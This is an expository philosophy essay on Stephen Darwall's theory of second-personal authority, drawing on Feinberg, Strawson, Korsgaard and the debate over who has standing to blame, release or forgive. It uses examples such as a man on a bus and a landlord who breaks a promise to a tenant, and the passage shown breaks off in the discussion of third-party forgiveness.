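# Second-personal authority: who can make a moral demand, and whether an AI can make one for people who were wronged

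## Making a claim and giving a reason

Second-personal authority is the authority to demand something of someone else and to hold that person answerable for doing it. It is called second-personal because an "I" addresses the demand to a "you". The term comes from the American philosopher Stephen Darwall, who argues that some reasons for acting exist only because somebody has authority of this kind. If Darwall is right, anyone who hears a moral complaint has to ask whose complaint it is as well as whether it is true.

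Darwall (2007), in *Law and the Second-Person Standpoint*, introduces the idea with an example in which someone is standing on your foot and you want him to get off. You might try to make him feel sorry for you. If that works, he will want your pain to stop, and he will see it as a bad state of the world that there is some reason to change. You might also point out, without appealing to his feelings, that pain is bad and that there would be less of it if he moved. Darwall thinks both approaches give the man the same reason to move, since sympathy only helps him notice a reason that already existed.

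Philosophers call such a reason agent-neutral, meaning that you can state it without mentioning the person who is to act on it. A bystander strong enough to shove the man aside has the same reason to end your pain, though the man is best placed to do it. You could make him aware of this reason with just a grimace or a whimper, and he would not be taking anything on your authority.

Or you can tell him to get off. You might do this as the person whose foot it is, claiming a right against him, as a member of a moral community whose members hold each other to keeping off people's feet, or as both. The reason you now give him is agent-relative, meaning that it concerns what he is doing to another person. Suppose that by staying where he is, he would stop two other people from each stepping on someone's foot. If only the amount of pain counts, he should stay. Your demand gives him no such reason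 to stay, because you are asking him to get off your foot, not to minimize the total amount of foot pain.

If the man accepts your demand as valid, he must also accept that you have the authority to make it and that you will have grounds for complaint if he stays put. The badness of pain alone doesn't make him answerable to you in this way. Darwall calls a reason second-personal when it would not exist if people had no authority to demand things of one another. A reviewer of Darwall's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews warns against reading him as saying that such a reason begins only when someone voices a demand. Some demands are in force whether or not anyone voices them, so the man had reason to mind your foot before you spoke.

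Darwall distinguishes this authority from a norm's strictness or weight. He imagines someone who carefully avoids stepping on people's feet and treats the norm against it as outweighing everything else, yet denies that anyone, even God, may demand that he comply. This man will behave better than most people, but he cannot consistently think that anyone has a right that he keep off their feet. Darwall says that in respecting the norm, he is not respecting them as persons. Similarly, logic requires everyone not to believe what contradicts the consequences of known premises, but a stranger has no authority to demand that you reason well. Someone working through a problem with you does, because you have both taken on a common task. Ordinary arrangements often create such authority. Darwall's example was his interview with Richard Marshall. He had agreed to take part, so the mere fact that Marshall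 asked a question gave him some reason to answer it.

### Nowheresville

Decades earlier, in *The Nature and Value of Rights*, the American philosopher Joel Feinberg (1970) imagined Nowheresville, a world very like ours except that hardly anyone has rights and nobody can demand anything as a right. He made it as attractive as he could without introducing rights.

Feinberg first gives his imagined world, Nowheresville, more kindness than the actual world contains. He remarks that this would not have satisfied Kant, who thought that an action has moral worth only if the person acts from a sense of duty. So Feinberg adds duties. The word "duty" once meant something due to someone, as a debt is due to a creditor, but he admits only the later, looser sense of anything one must do. Drivers in Nowheresville must stop at red lights, but they owe this to the law, not to one another. When two of them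 collide, neither has a grievance against the other, no matter who was at fault. People there also have duties of charity, though no particular poor person can claim the gift.

Feinberg next adds desert to Nowheresville. A servant who has worked splendidly deserves a reward, and a decent master will give one, but if the master forgets, the servant has no grounds for complaint. Feinberg notes that tips began this way. The strangest addition is a "sovereign right-monopoly". People in Nowheresville make promises, sign contracts and marry, but they owe the resulting duties only to God or to a ruler. A man who breaks his word to his neighbour may harm the neighbour, but he wrongs only God or the ruler. Feinberg compares him to a small boy who has kicked his brother. The boy will gladly apologise to his father but balks at apologising to his brother, because that would admit that his brother is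 someone he can wrong.

According to Feinberg, Nowheresville lacks the activity of claiming. Its people may resort to force or trickery when others treat them badly, but it does not occur to them to demand anything as their due. Similarly, a highwayman demands your purse without claiming that it is rightfully his. Feinberg thinks that where there are rights, the claim explains the duty. Tuck must pay *because* the money is due to Nip, and it is up to Nip whether to insist on it.

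Feinberg also distinguishes two meanings of the verb "claim". Any passer-by can claim that an umbrella is yours, which is just a forceful way of stating a fact. But only you or your representative can claim the umbrella, in the sense of calling for its return as a matter of right. He makes this point about legal claims, which have legal consequences that a bystander's remark does not. It is much less clear how far the point holds for moral claims, where no official rejects claims made by the wrong person.

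Feinberg thinks the loss matters, even where everyone is kind, because of self-respect. Having rights lets people look others in the eye as equals, and he suggests that what we call human dignity may simply be "the recognizable capacity to assert claims". In Pomona College's *Claims and self-respect Notes for February 15*, a teacher fairly objects that the ability to criticise might be enough for self-respect. A driver in Nowheresville can say that the other driver broke the law. But anyone who saw the crash could say the same, so criticism still falls short of what the injured driver in the actual world can do. Whether self-respect requires that further ability is a separate question, and Feinberg asserts the connection more than he argues for it. His thought experiment is better evidence that claiming is a distinct activity than that nobody could keep their self-respect without it.

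Feinberg and Darwall also use "duty" and "obligation" differently. The man who scrupulously avoids stepping on other people's feet has a duty in the loose sense that Feinberg allows into Nowheresville. In Darwall's view, the man can't even think of himself as morally obligated, because anyone with a moral obligation is answerable to someone for it.

### Resentment, indignation and guilt

People seldom put their moral demands into words; more often they get angry. The British philosopher P. F. Strawson centred his lecture on free will, *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), on such reactions. He observes that if someone treads on your hand out of contempt, it may hurt no more than if he did it by accident while trying to help you, but you will resent him in a way you would not if it were an accident. People care a great deal about the attitudes that others' actions show towards them. Strawson called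 people's emotional responses to these attitudes, such as gratitude and hurt, reactive attitudes.

Mason (2013), in *Attitudes, Reactive*, describes a similar case in which someone steps on your toe on a crowded bus. Suppose a man on that bus notices that his boot is on a woman's toes and leaves it there because moving it would be a nuisance. The woman feels resentment, a passenger across the aisle feels indignation, and the man later feels guilt. On Strawson's account, the same demand for some degree of regard lies behind all three feelings. The woman makes the demand on her own behalf, the passenger makes it on her behalf, and the man makes it of himself.

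Strawson describes indignation as resentment on behalf of another, then adds that one can also be indignant about one's own treatment. The attitude is distinctive because one *can* feel it for other people. He doubts that any ordinary human being feels resentment for himself without feeling indignation for others, or the reverse. Someone who resented every slight to himself and felt nothing at slights to others would be close to what Strawson calls a moral solipsist.

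Excuses show what these attitudes presuppose. If it turns out that another passenger pushed the man, the woman's resentment should fade, but she still sees him as someone from whom she can expect regard. "He's only a child" instead invites her to drop that expectation, wholly or in part, and to take what Strawson calls the objective attitude, which means thinking about how to manage, treat or train someone. Strawson says we can fight with a person we see wholly in this way, but we can't quarrel with him. Young children fall in between, and their parents gradually move from the objective attitude to expecting regard from them.

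Strawson wrote that "the making of the demand is the proneness to such attitudes", and Darwall adopted this idea. In *Bipolar Obligation*, Darwall (2013) argues that resentment, indignation and guilt all implicitly address a demand to someone, whereas disgust and contempt do not. You can find the man on the bus disgusting without asking anything of him. Darwall also warns that "second person" does not mean "second party". The passenger across the aisle is a third party to the injury, but her indignation is still second-personal because she too is holding the man to a demand.

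All this describes what people feel and the authority they assume they have in feeling it. It does not show that they have that authority. A duke may sincerely resent a footman for looking him in the eye, even though the footman has done him no wrong.

### Two meanings of "standing"

Philosophers usually call the authority to make a claim or demand, or to blame, "standing", a term they took from the law. In *Standing and Accountability*, Radzik (2023) treats standing as eligibility to blame, forgive or apologise, not as a measure of how well someone does it. Radzik also reports that critics find philosophers maddeningly unclear about what standing is. There is more agreement on what may put it in doubt. On the standard accounts that Yaure describes in *Why Does Possessing Standing to Blame Matter?*, a person's standing to blame may be in doubt if they have no stake in the wrong, are hypocritical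 about it, or are complicit in it. If the indignant passenger has her own heel on somebody's toes, what she says about the man's boot is still true, but he may well object that she is doing the same thing.

"Moral standing" also has a different use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* gives it as another name for moral status, which an entity has if it matters morally for its own sake. According to an earlier version of the entry, mistreating an animal that has moral status wrongs the animal, because people owe it better. In this sense, people can have obligations to an entity with moral status even if it cannot say anything about them.

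Someone who carelessly treads on a baby's foot wrongs the baby. The baby's howl, like the whimper in Darwall's example, alerts an adult to the pain without making a demand of him. Feinberg (1974), in *The Rights of Animals and Unborn Generations*, rejects some writers' conclusion that a creature unable to claim rights cannot have any. He replies that babies plainly do have legal rights, which courts enforce at the request of proxies who speak in the babies' names. He sees no conceptual bar to doing the same for a dog whose trustee has embezzled the money that its owner left for its care. But he denies that things without interests can have rights. The Taj Mahal has custodians, but it has no good of its own, so no one could owe it anything.

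This fits a little awkwardly with his earlier suggestion that dignity is the capacity to assert claims, since an infant can't assert claims and someone else has to do it. Standing and status can also differ in the other direction, since the passer-by who knows whose umbrella it is has full moral status but still can't claim the umbrella for himself.

In the bus example, several people could tell the man, "Move your boot, you're hurting that foot." The speaker could be the woman, looking down at her own foot, the passenger across the aisle, a friend she has asked to speak up for her, or a stranger who decides to do so unasked. In every case, the pain is equally bad and the man breaks the same norm. If the words and the reasons are the same, does it matter who says them?

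## Darwall's account of the authority to demand

Darwall thinks it matters who makes a demand, because a demand gives someone a reason to act only if whoever makes it has the authority to do so. In *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006), where he set out this theory, he argues that this authority cannot come from the good that demands do, and that without it nobody would have any moral obligations. He also argues that anyone who makes a demand of another person, even an officer giving an order, is committed to regarding that person as an equal.

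### Four notions in a circle

In *The Value of Autonomy and Autonomy of the Will*, Darwall (2006) imagines a middle-aged woman visiting her parents, who keep urging her to eat her broccoli. Like the person whose foot is being stepped on, she could appeal to their concern for her or tell them to stop.

If she is entitled to tell them this, she has the authority to demand it, and her demand is valid. Her parents then have a second-personal reason to stop, and they are accountable to her for stopping. Darwall defines each of these four notions by means of the others:

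- Someone has *authority to demand* things of you if and only if you have a second-personal reason to comply with her valid demands and are accountable to her for complying.
- A *valid demand* is one that someone with this authority is entitled to make of you, and that gives you a second-personal reason to comply and some accountability to her for doing so.
- You are *accountable to someone* if and only if she has the authority to make some valid demand of you, which gives you a second-personal reason.
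- A *second-personal reason* is one that consists in, or comes from, a valid demand by someone who has authority over you and to whom you are accountable for complying.

Darwall accepts that these definitions would teach nothing to someone who had never grasped any of the four. In his 2006 book he writes, "There is no way to break into this circle from outside it" (quoted in Miller 2014, *“Freedom and Resentment” and Consequentialism*). He thinks an argument can conclude that someone has authority only if its premises already assume somebody's authority.

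Darwall supports this mainly by arguing that other starting points don't produce authority. Suppose the parents are right that their daughter would be healthier if she ate the broccoli, even allowing for the downsides of nagging her. They then have a reason to want her to eat it, but she may still tell them to mind their own business. A strict rule doesn't produce authority either. The man who carefully avoids stepping on other people's feet follows such a rule but denies that anyone may hold him to it.

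On Darwall's account, expertise alone doesn't give someone the authority to make demands. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz proposed that someone has authority over you if you would act better on the reasons you already have by following her directives than by relying on your own judgment. Stern (2014), in *Darwall on Second-Personal Ethics*, reports Darwall's counterexample of an expert in Chinese cooking who tells you how to prepare a meal. You will cook better if you do as he says, so he meets Raz's condition, but he can't demand that you do it, and you wouldn't be disobeying him if you ignored his advice.

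These examples make a good case that being beneficial, being required by a rule and being wise are all different from being something that someone may demand, but they don't prove that every possible starting point will fail. A difference between two ideas also doesn't settle how the things themselves are related. The idea of a benefit may not contain the idea of authority, yet people might have authority over their own diet partly because having it is good for them. Darwall leaves some room for this. In *Morality from the Second-Person Standpoint*, an interview with Dall'Agnol (2006), he said that one could argue for a form of utilitarianism from the premise that all persons may demand equal attention to their preferences. He did not say that the argument would convince anyone, but it would start inside the circle because its premise is already about what people may demand.

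### The wrong kind of reason

Many philosophers have justified blame and punishment on the grounds that they discourage bad behaviour. Darwall objects that the good effects of blaming someone are the wrong kind of reason to think that the person is to blame. He credits this objection to Strawson and calls it "Strawson's Point".

Whether the man on the bus is to blame doesn't depend on whether blaming him does any good. If another passenger shoved him onto the woman's toes, he is not to blame, even if the glares he gets make people hold on tightly and watch where they put their feet for the rest of the journey. If nobody shoved him and he just couldn't be bothered to move, he is to blame, even if no reproach will ever change him and nobody else is there to learn from it.

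Once the woman learns about the shove, she also can't sustain her resentment by reflecting on how much it improves the other passengers' behaviour. She could pretend to resent him for the sake of that effect, but she wouldn't actually resent him. Darwall argues similarly that if punishing people deters crime, that gives us a reason to want the authority to punish, but it doesn't give us the authority. He raises the same objection to philosophers who think that a crime followed by suffering makes a more fitting whole than a crime alone, since this fittingness does not authorise anyone to inflict the suffering.

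A utilitarian can accept everything I have described on the bus without giving up the idea that blame rests on its effects.

The rule with the best effects may well be to blame only people who have done wrong without an excuse, and under that rule nobody would blame the man who was shoved. Darwall replies, in words that Miller quotes, that this "just seems to postpone the difficulty". A useful rule gives people a reason to adopt it and to treat each other as accountable under it, but it does not follow that they are accountable. The utilitarian will answer that being accountable just means living under such a rule. The bus case can't settle this dispute, because both sides agree about whom to blame. Darwall depends here on his earlier claim that nothing outside the circle can yield authority.

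Miller also doubts that Strawson made Strawson's Point. The remark that good effects are not the right sort of basis for blame comes from an imagined pessimist in the free will debate, whom Strawson was trying to reconcile with an optimist who justifies blame by its effects. Strawson ends his lecture by saying that the optimist's position is right if it is radically modified. On Miller's reading, Strawson thought that good effects look like the wrong kind of reason while we are involved with other people in the ordinary way, but not from every point of view. As Miller says, this leaves Darwall's own argument intact, though without Strawson's support.

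### Obligation and blame

Darwall draws on the utilitarian John Stuart Mill to get from blame to obligation. Mill wrote that when we call an act wrong, we imply that the person ought to be punished for it, by the law, by other people's opinion or by his own conscience. He said a duty may be "exacted from a person, as one exacts a debt". Darwall thinks "punishment" is too strong a word for many cases, but he keeps the central idea that an act is wrong only if the person would be to blame for doing it without an excuse.

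Someone with an excuse may not deserve blame even if they act wrongly, as when a person screams at a colleague an hour after a bereavement. The link with blame also separates obligations from other good moral reasons. You may have an excellent moral reason to give a kidney to a stranger, but nobody may blame you for refusing. Darwall (2017) argues in *What Are Moral Reasons?* that, for this reason, we cannot explain what it is for an act to be obligatory by how strongly moral reasons recommend it.

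Blaming someone means holding him to a demand, and a demand is valid only if somebody has the authority to make it. So if wrong acts are those that people may blame us for doing without an excuse, people also have the authority to demand that we avoid them. Moral obligations are therefore what the moral community, meaning everyone who can be held accountable, may demand of its members. Darwall's later paper, *Why Obligations Can't Be Bipolar (Directed) All the Way Down*, adds that someone who breaks a promise is accountable both to this community and, separately, to the person he made it to.

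Stern presents the theory as an answer to the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. In 1958 she argued that people who talk of moral obligation without believing in a divine lawgiver are like people trying to keep the criminal law when nobody can enact or enforce it. She thought society could not take God's place because societies have demanded persecution and permitted slavery. Darwall puts the moral community in the lawgiver's place, but obligations depend on what its members could legitimately demand. On his account, slave owners were therefore obliged not to own slaves even where none of their neighbours objected.

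One can accept that obligation and blame go together and still wonder which explains the other. Perhaps we may demand that people not do certain things because those things are already wrong. R. Jay Wallace argues that a person can wrong someone without flouting any demand.

### What anyone who makes a demand must assume

The account so far doesn't imply that people are equals, because the authority to make moral demands could belong to God alone, or to the heads of families. Darwall tries to rule this out by asking what you have to assume to make a demand of anyone.

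He calls these assumptions normative felicity conditions. A felicity condition must hold for an utterance to count as the act it is meant to be. Darwall's conditions must hold for a demand to give the addressee a second-personal reason. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives the example of a Red Army sergeant who orders a private in the White Army to do push-ups. The private may understand the order, but he has no reason to obey it.

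Darwall's argument, which Schaab, in *Kant and the Second Person*, reconstructs in detail, runs roughly as follows:

1. To address a demand to someone is to try to get her to do something because you have the authority to demand it, and to hold her accountable for doing it.
2. Threats and bribes are different. They work on what she already fears or wants, and they work equally well for people who have no authority.
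3. So in addressing a demand, you assume that she can recognise your authority and freely comply because of it.
4. You also assume that she can hold herself to the demand. If you blame her for ignoring it, you imply that she should be able to see for herself that she is to blame.
5. She can see this only from a point of view that you both share, from which she can make the same demand of herself.
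6. So you assume that she has the authority to hold herself accountable, and that she could reasonably accept your authority over her from that shared point of view.
7. She has this standing simply because she is able to make demands, recognise them and answer for her response. You have it for the same reason.
8. To have this standing is to have the dignity of a person. So anyone who addresses a demand is committed to the equal dignity of everyone who can make and answer demands.

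The early steps are plausible because blame differs from advice. If you tell a friend, "Trust me, you should take these pills," she has a reason to take them even if she could never understand how they work. But Darwall points out that you can't sensibly blame someone for ignoring a reason she couldn't have appreciated even after you explained it to her. He calls the ability to appreciate such reasons, and to hold oneself to them, second-personal competence.

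Very young children lack this competence, so their parents may give little weight to a protest against broccoli and consider only what is good for the child. They are not entitled to treat a middle-aged daughter this way, even if broccoli is just as good for her. Adults can lack the competence too. When Dall'Agnol asked about someone acting under hypnosis, Darwall replied that holding a person responsible amounts to betting that the person is free, and that we may lose the bet. The argument therefore concerns what people have to assume when they make demands, and does not prove that the assumption is true.

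Darwall applies the argument even to God. Samuel Pufendorf, a seventeenth-century German jurist, held that all obligations come from God's commands and distinguished God's rightful authority from mere power. As Stern explains, Darwall replies that if God's authority is legitimate, human beings must have authority over themselves, and so over one another. To hold people accountable rather than merely frighten them, God would have to regard them as able to hold themselves accountable.

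The difficult steps are the sixth and seventh. Being able to hold yourself to a demand is different from having the authority to do so. And even if you have authority over yourself, it is not obvious that you can demand anything of the person giving you orders.

### The sergeant's order

Darwall's hardest case involves two people who are plainly unequal. A sergeant orders a private to do ten push-ups. Her rank entitles her to give him orders, and he is not entitled to give her any.

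The first four steps apply easily to her. She expects the private to do the push-ups because she has ordered them, not because exercise is healthy or because she would enjoy watching him, and she thinks he would be to blame if he refused without an excuse. None of this is specifically moral. A customer who asks a waiter for another round and a man who demands a duel over an insult to his family also assume that the other person can recognise what is asked and act on it.

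To bring out the equality, Darwall adds that the sergeant sees the private is about to disobey and reminds him that she can put him in detention. This is notice of a legitimate sanction if she has the authority to detain him, but just a threat if she doesn't. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart drew a similar distinction between obligating people and merely obliging them, as a gunman does when he makes you hand over your money. According to Darwall, the sergeant must recognise that threatening the private with detention would violate his standing if she had no right to do it. So he may also demand something of her, as a free and rational person, whatever his rank.

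According to Darwall, anyone who makes a demand assumes that she has the authority to make it, that this authority gives the addressee a reason to comply, and that he can recognise both and answer for what he does. The sergeant's authority comes from the army, and the private's equality with her only limits what she may order and how she may enforce it. The authority to make a moral demand comes from the equal standing of persons, so the woman on the bus needs no rank or contract to tell the man to move his boot.

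The argument from the threat of detention has a gap, however. The sergeant might think that unauthorised threats are wrong only because army regulations forbid them. On that view, her threat would wrong the army and not the private, much as people in Feinberg's Nowheresville can wrong only God or their ruler. To think that the threat wrongs the private, she must already believe that he can make claims against her, which is what the argument was supposed to establish.

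### Korsgaard's doubt

The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard raises a closely related problem, though she is sympathetic to much of the theory. In *Autonomy and the Second Person Within* (2007), she calls the idea of a second-personal reason an advance because it explains what it is to owe something *to* someone, and not just to have a duty to treat them in a certain way.

Korsgaard and Darwall disagree about where morality starts. Korsgaard follows Kant and begins with a single person deciding what to do. She thinks people have authority over themselves, and are answerable to themselves, because they can step back from their desires and ask whether to act on them. She concedes that this shows only that I owe it to *myself* to treat you in a certain way, and that we need second-personal reasons to show that I owe it to you.

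Darwall denies that we can derive morality from a single person's deliberation. He imagines a "naive practical reasoner", who takes his desires as evidence of what is valuable and acts to bring about whatever seems best. This reasoner acts for reasons, but nothing in his thinking commits him to accepting anyone's authority, including his own.

Korsgaard uses this character to object to Darwall, imagining a commander and a soldier who are both naive in a similar way. They believe that it is good for inferiors to obey superiors, and that rank alone makes it right for her to command and for him to submit and answer for his conduct. She gives orders, he obeys because of her rank, and both would blame him if he didn't. They seem to have everything a demand requires without thinking of themselves as equals. Most nonmoral demands rest on some established relation like theirs. If rank or role is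 enough for all of these, only demands that are already moral will presuppose equality, and Darwall's argument will not lead anyone from ordinary demands to morality.

In *Reply to Korsgaard, Wallace, and Watson* (2007), Darwall clarifies how far he departs from Kant. Schaab reports that Darwall regards the second-person standpoint as itself a first-person one. Someone who receives a demand must still decide for herself what to do, but she does so as a person who already stands in relations of authority with others. Darwall rejects the attempt to derive morality from a deliberating individual without such relations. He also says in the reply that Kant's Categorical Imperative, the principle of acting only in ways that one could will as a universal law, is "the form that moral reasoning would have to take" if we are to hold people responsible for the conclusions they reach.

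This suggests an answer to the case of the commander and the soldier. If the soldier is to blame for disobeying, he must have been able to work out for himself that he should obey. If he asks why rank should count, he needs an answer he could accept as a free and rational person, and "superiors command inferiors" only restates that rank counts. A commander with no better answer can still force him to obey, but on Darwall's account she can't hold him accountable.

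It is a good answer to the question of what would make her authority legitimate, but Korsgaard asked what the two of them have to assume, and the soldier never asks why rank should count. Darwall can say that people may be committed to things they have never thought about. But the soldier is committed to equality only if authority has to be justifiable to each person as free and rational, and someone who thinks authority rests on rank alone will deny this requirement. The argument gives people who already accept the requirement a good explanation of why they must treat others as equals, but it is much less clear that it could persuade the commander.

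Pauer-Studer (2010), in *The Moral Standpoint*, has a different worry: she grants that blame presupposes an ability to reason well, but finds nothing distinctively second-personal in the reasoning itself. In an example she takes from Kant, a prince threatens to execute a man unless he gives false evidence against someone honourable. If others blame the man for giving in, they assume he could have seen that he ought to refuse. But he can see this by asking himself whether everyone could act as the prince wants him to.

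Korsgaard also asks why anyone has to make demands at all. Someone might never hold others to anything or resent what they do. According to Korsgaard, Darwall thinks this would be psychologically very difficult, since even Stalin felt resentment and made excuses for himself, but he admits that it would not be incoherent. Darwall answers that such a person would miss reasons that really exist. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews wonders why we shouldn't instead call this person a different kind of rational agent, as an oak is a different kind of living thing and no worse for being unable to walk. Darwall argues that second-personal reasons fit the leading theories of what reasons are, which shows that they could exist but not that everyone has them. Still, anyone who complains about how others treat him can make little use of this objection, because he is already making demands.

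### The later books

In 2013 Darwall published two volumes of essays, *Morality, Authority, and Law* and *Honor, History, and Relationship*, which mostly extend and defend his 2006 theory. Stern describes an essay in which Darwall tries to derive a particular obligation from the structure of demands alone. Darwall argues that if holding people accountable requires that they be able to hold themselves accountable, then we have at least some obligation not to take that ability away from them. Another essay applies the theory to promises. Philosophers have long been puzzled that people can bind themselves just by saying that they do, and Darwall thinks this is less puzzling if people already have authority over themselves and one another.

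The essays on honour bear more directly on Korsgaard's commander and soldier. In them, Darwall contrasts respect for persons with respect for social position. In a culture of honour, people defer to those above them, and someone who fails to live up to his position feels shame and meets with contempt. Where people respect each other as persons, they hold each other accountable, and someone who fails feels guilt and meets with blame. Darwall could therefore say that when a commander and a soldier believe only in rank, the soldier defers to the commander but is not accountable to him. But real armies do hold soldiers accountable for disobeying orders, and it would be odd if they stopped doing so whenever the soldiers believed only in rank.

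*The Heart and Its Attitudes* (2024) changes the theory more. In 2006 Darwall concentrated on resentment, indignation and guilt, through which we hold people to demands, and left aside many of the other attitudes Strawson had called reactive. According to Mason Bizri's (2025) review of the book, *The Heart & Its Attitudes*, Darwall now calls these three "attitudes of the will" and sets beside them "attitudes of the heart", such as love, trust, gratitude and hurt feelings. With attitudes of the heart we also call for a response, but we invite it rather than demand it. If you tell a friend that she has hurt you, you may be hoping that she will open up to you in return, which you could not order her to do.

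To cover both groups, Darwall now uses "second-personal" more broadly, for attitudes that we naturally express by addressing someone as "you" and through which we seek something in return. Mason Bizri asks whether the word still adds anything to "reciprocating". She notes that contempt might qualify too, since one can tell someone "You are shameful" and expect him to feel ashamed. Darwall had excluded contempt because it makes no demand. The broader use does not change his account of authority, but an attitude can now be second-personal without involving any claim to authority.

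## What the wronged party can do that others cannot

Suppose a tenant agrees to stay on in a draughty flat because her landlord promises to keep the heating on all winter. In January he switches it off to save money. A neighbour who is her friend hears about it, and a stranger reads about it in the local paper. All three can see that the landlord has done wrong and can say so. But if the tenant decides to spend February at her sister's, only she can release the landlord from his promise until March.

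In his essay on bipolar obligation, Darwall explains this by distinguishing two kinds of second-personal authority. The tenant has individual authority because the landlord made the promise to her, and she may choose whether to use it. Everyone, including the landlord, has representative authority, which is the authority they have as members of the moral community to hold him to his obligations. The word "representative" is a little misleading, because the neighbour and the stranger don't need to speak for the tenant to have this authority. When they blame the landlord, they second a demand that, according to Darwall, the moral community already makes of everyone.

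### Wrong and wronging

Darwall starts from the American philosopher Michael Thompson's distinction between two families of moral statement. The first includes "doing A is wrong", "not doing A is obligatory" and "doing B is permissible". These statements are about what someone may or must do, and they needn't mention anyone else. The second includes "X wronged Y by doing A", "X has a duty to Y not to do A" and "Y has a right against X that X not do A". These always mention two parties, whom Thompson compares to the opposite poles of an electrical apparatus, so Darwall calls an obligation that one person owes another a bipolar obligation. Other philosophers call it a directed obligation.

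The fact that switching off the heating was wrong doesn't by itself imply that it wronged anybody. Darwall suggests that we may have obligations not to foul the environment or wantonly destroy beauty, whether or not we owe this to anyone. If the landlord cut down a magnificent old tree that nobody ever visited, he might do wrong without wronging anyone. But Darwall thinks that if the landlord wronged the tenant, then what he did was also wrong, at least other things being equal.

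The American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld observed that the tenant's right to the heating and the landlord's duty to her to provide it are a single relation, described from each side. Lawyers and philosophers call this kind of right a claim right. Hohfeld distinguished claims from three other things that people also call rights, and Fritz and Miller explain all four clearly in *A Standing Asymmetry Between Blame and Forgiveness*. Someone has a privilege to do something if she has no duty not to do it. A power is the ability to change people's rights or duties, and an immunity protects someone's rights from being changed by others. The tenant has a claim to the heating, a privilege to complain about the cold, a power to release the landlord from his promise, and an immunity, because the neighbour can't release him for her.

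Duties and claims don't pair perfectly. If someone does you a great favour, you may owe her gratitude, but it sounds strained to say she has a right to it. Darwall concedes that she may have something less than a full claim right, though she can at least take your ingratitude personally.

The tenant's power to release the landlord is what philosophers call a normative power, because she changes what he is obliged to do just by communicating with him. Her preferences alone don't change it. He still owes her the heating if she secretly likes a cold flat but has said nothing, and he doesn't owe it if she hates the cold but tells him to leave the heating off. Darwall makes a similar point about Feinberg's Nowheresville, where people might think it wrong to step on the foot of anyone who minds. They would then have to find out who minds and take that into account, but nobody there could *permit*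 anyone to step on her foot.

### The tenant's powers

The table shows what each of the four people can do about the heating. It does not cover whether the tenant could authorise someone else to act for her.

| | Tenant | Neighbour | Stranger | Landlord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insist that the landlord keep his promise | Yes, if she chooses | Only as anyone may demand that people meet their obligations | Only as anyone may | Can hold himself to it |
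| Release the landlord | Yes | No | No | No |
| Complain on their own behalf | Yes | No | No | No |
| Demand an apology or compensation | Yes | No, but can say that the landlord owes the tenant one | No, but can say that he owes her one | No |
| Accept an apology for the broken promise | Yes | No | No | No |
| Forgive | Yes | Disputed | Disputed, but most philosophers say no | Not in the tenant's place |
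| Blame | Yes | Yes, with standing | Yes, with standing | Yes, by feeling guilty |

The tenant can end the neighbour's demand by releasing the landlord from his promise, but the neighbour has no such power over her demand. If she merely keeps quiet, perhaps because she is afraid of losing the flat, the landlord is still breaking his promise and the neighbour may still tell him to keep it.

An apology also needs the right recipient. Darwall imagines a victim who finds a sincere, regretful admission of guilt in the wrongdoer's diary. It is not an apology unless he addressed it to her, because someone who apologises is answering to a person who may accept or refuse the apology. If the landlord told the stranger how sorry he was, the stranger might think better of him, but the landlord would still owe the tenant an apology.

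The tenant can have some of these powers without the others. Suppose the landlord switched off the heating because an engineer smelled gas. The tenant might still have a claim to the cost of an electric heater, but she would have no reason to resent him. Darwall mentions legal cases like this, in which someone can claim compensation for a transgression that was nobody's fault. The legal philosopher Jules Coleman says such acts infringe a right without violating it.

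Darwall compares the two kinds of authority to civil and criminal law. In his comparison, civil law corresponds to the obligations that people owe one another, and criminal law to morality in general. The tenant decides whether to sue for breach of contract, and if she chooses not to, the neighbour and the state generally can't sue for her. But if cutting off a tenant's heating in winter is also a crime, the public and its officials decide whether to prosecute, even though she is the victim.

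The comparison works well for the tenant, but less well for everyone else. A prosecutor may drop a case because it would cost too much, but Darwall says representative authority is not discretionary, so nobody can decide on behalf of the moral community that the landlord is no longer to blame. Morality also has no prosecutors, so every passer-by is entitled to take up the case. Darwall limits this slightly in a footnote, where he says the wronged party arguably has standing to voice her resentment to the wrongdoer, while others don't necessarily have the same standing to voice their blame.

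Darwall also argues that individual authority can't exist without representative authority. He asks what it would take for a wrongdoer to acknowledge a victim's complaint, using the example of Robert Mugabe and the Zimbabwean dissidents his government had beaten. The landlord would acknowledge the tenant's complaint only if he accepted that her resentment was warranted because he was culpable. He could let her shout at him, or put up with her anger as part of the business of renting out flats, without accepting this. If he did accept it, he would feel guilty, and so make a demand of himself that anyone else could also make of him.

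Nietzsche offers a way to resist this argument. He accepted debts, and creditors who get angry and retaliate when a debtor fails to pay. He objected only to the later idea that the debtor should have a guilty conscience. So someone could think that the landlord owes the tenant a debt without thinking that he is to blame from anyone else's point of view. Darwall replies that a debt of this sort is not a moral obligation, because a debtor who fails to pay it does not wrong the creditor. That seems right, but it depends on what he means by "wrong". The argument shows that nobody can think of herself as morally wronged while denying that anyone did wrong. It doesn't show which idea is more basic, and R. Jay Wallace thinks it is directed obligation.

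A utilitarian who bases blame on useful rules could explain the tenant's powers in the same way, since promising is more useful if the person who receives a promise can insist on it, waive it and complain if it is broken. Darwall answers that the landlord would then be obliged to follow a useful rule, but would not owe this to the tenant.

### Can anyone else forgive?

Most philosophers who write about forgiveness have held that only victims can forgive. In *Taking it Personally*, Chaplin sets out a common argument for this. You can forgive someone only if you are entitled to resent what he did, and only the victim can resent it, because resentment is a response to wrongs against oneself. On this view, the neighbour is indignant with the landlord but has no resentment to give up. Other philosophers compare forgiving someone to cancelling a debt, which only the creditor can do.

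Pettigrove challenged this consensus in *The Standing to Forgive* (2009). He argues that forgiving usually involves getting over one's hostility, repairing a relationship and coming to think better of the wrongdoer. None of these is strictly necessary, but someone who does all three seems to have forgiven. The neighbour could do all three. He might stop speaking to the landlord out of anger, then later make up with him and decide that he isn't such a bad man. Pettigrove also thinks that people can resent wrongs done to those they care about, and he points out that third parties do cancel debts, as in bankruptcy and arbitration.

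The bankruptcy example doesn't help Pettigrove much. A court that discharges a debt takes away the creditor's claim whether or not she agrees, and it can do this only because the law authorizes it to. Pettigrove doesn't think the neighbour can take away the tenant's claim.

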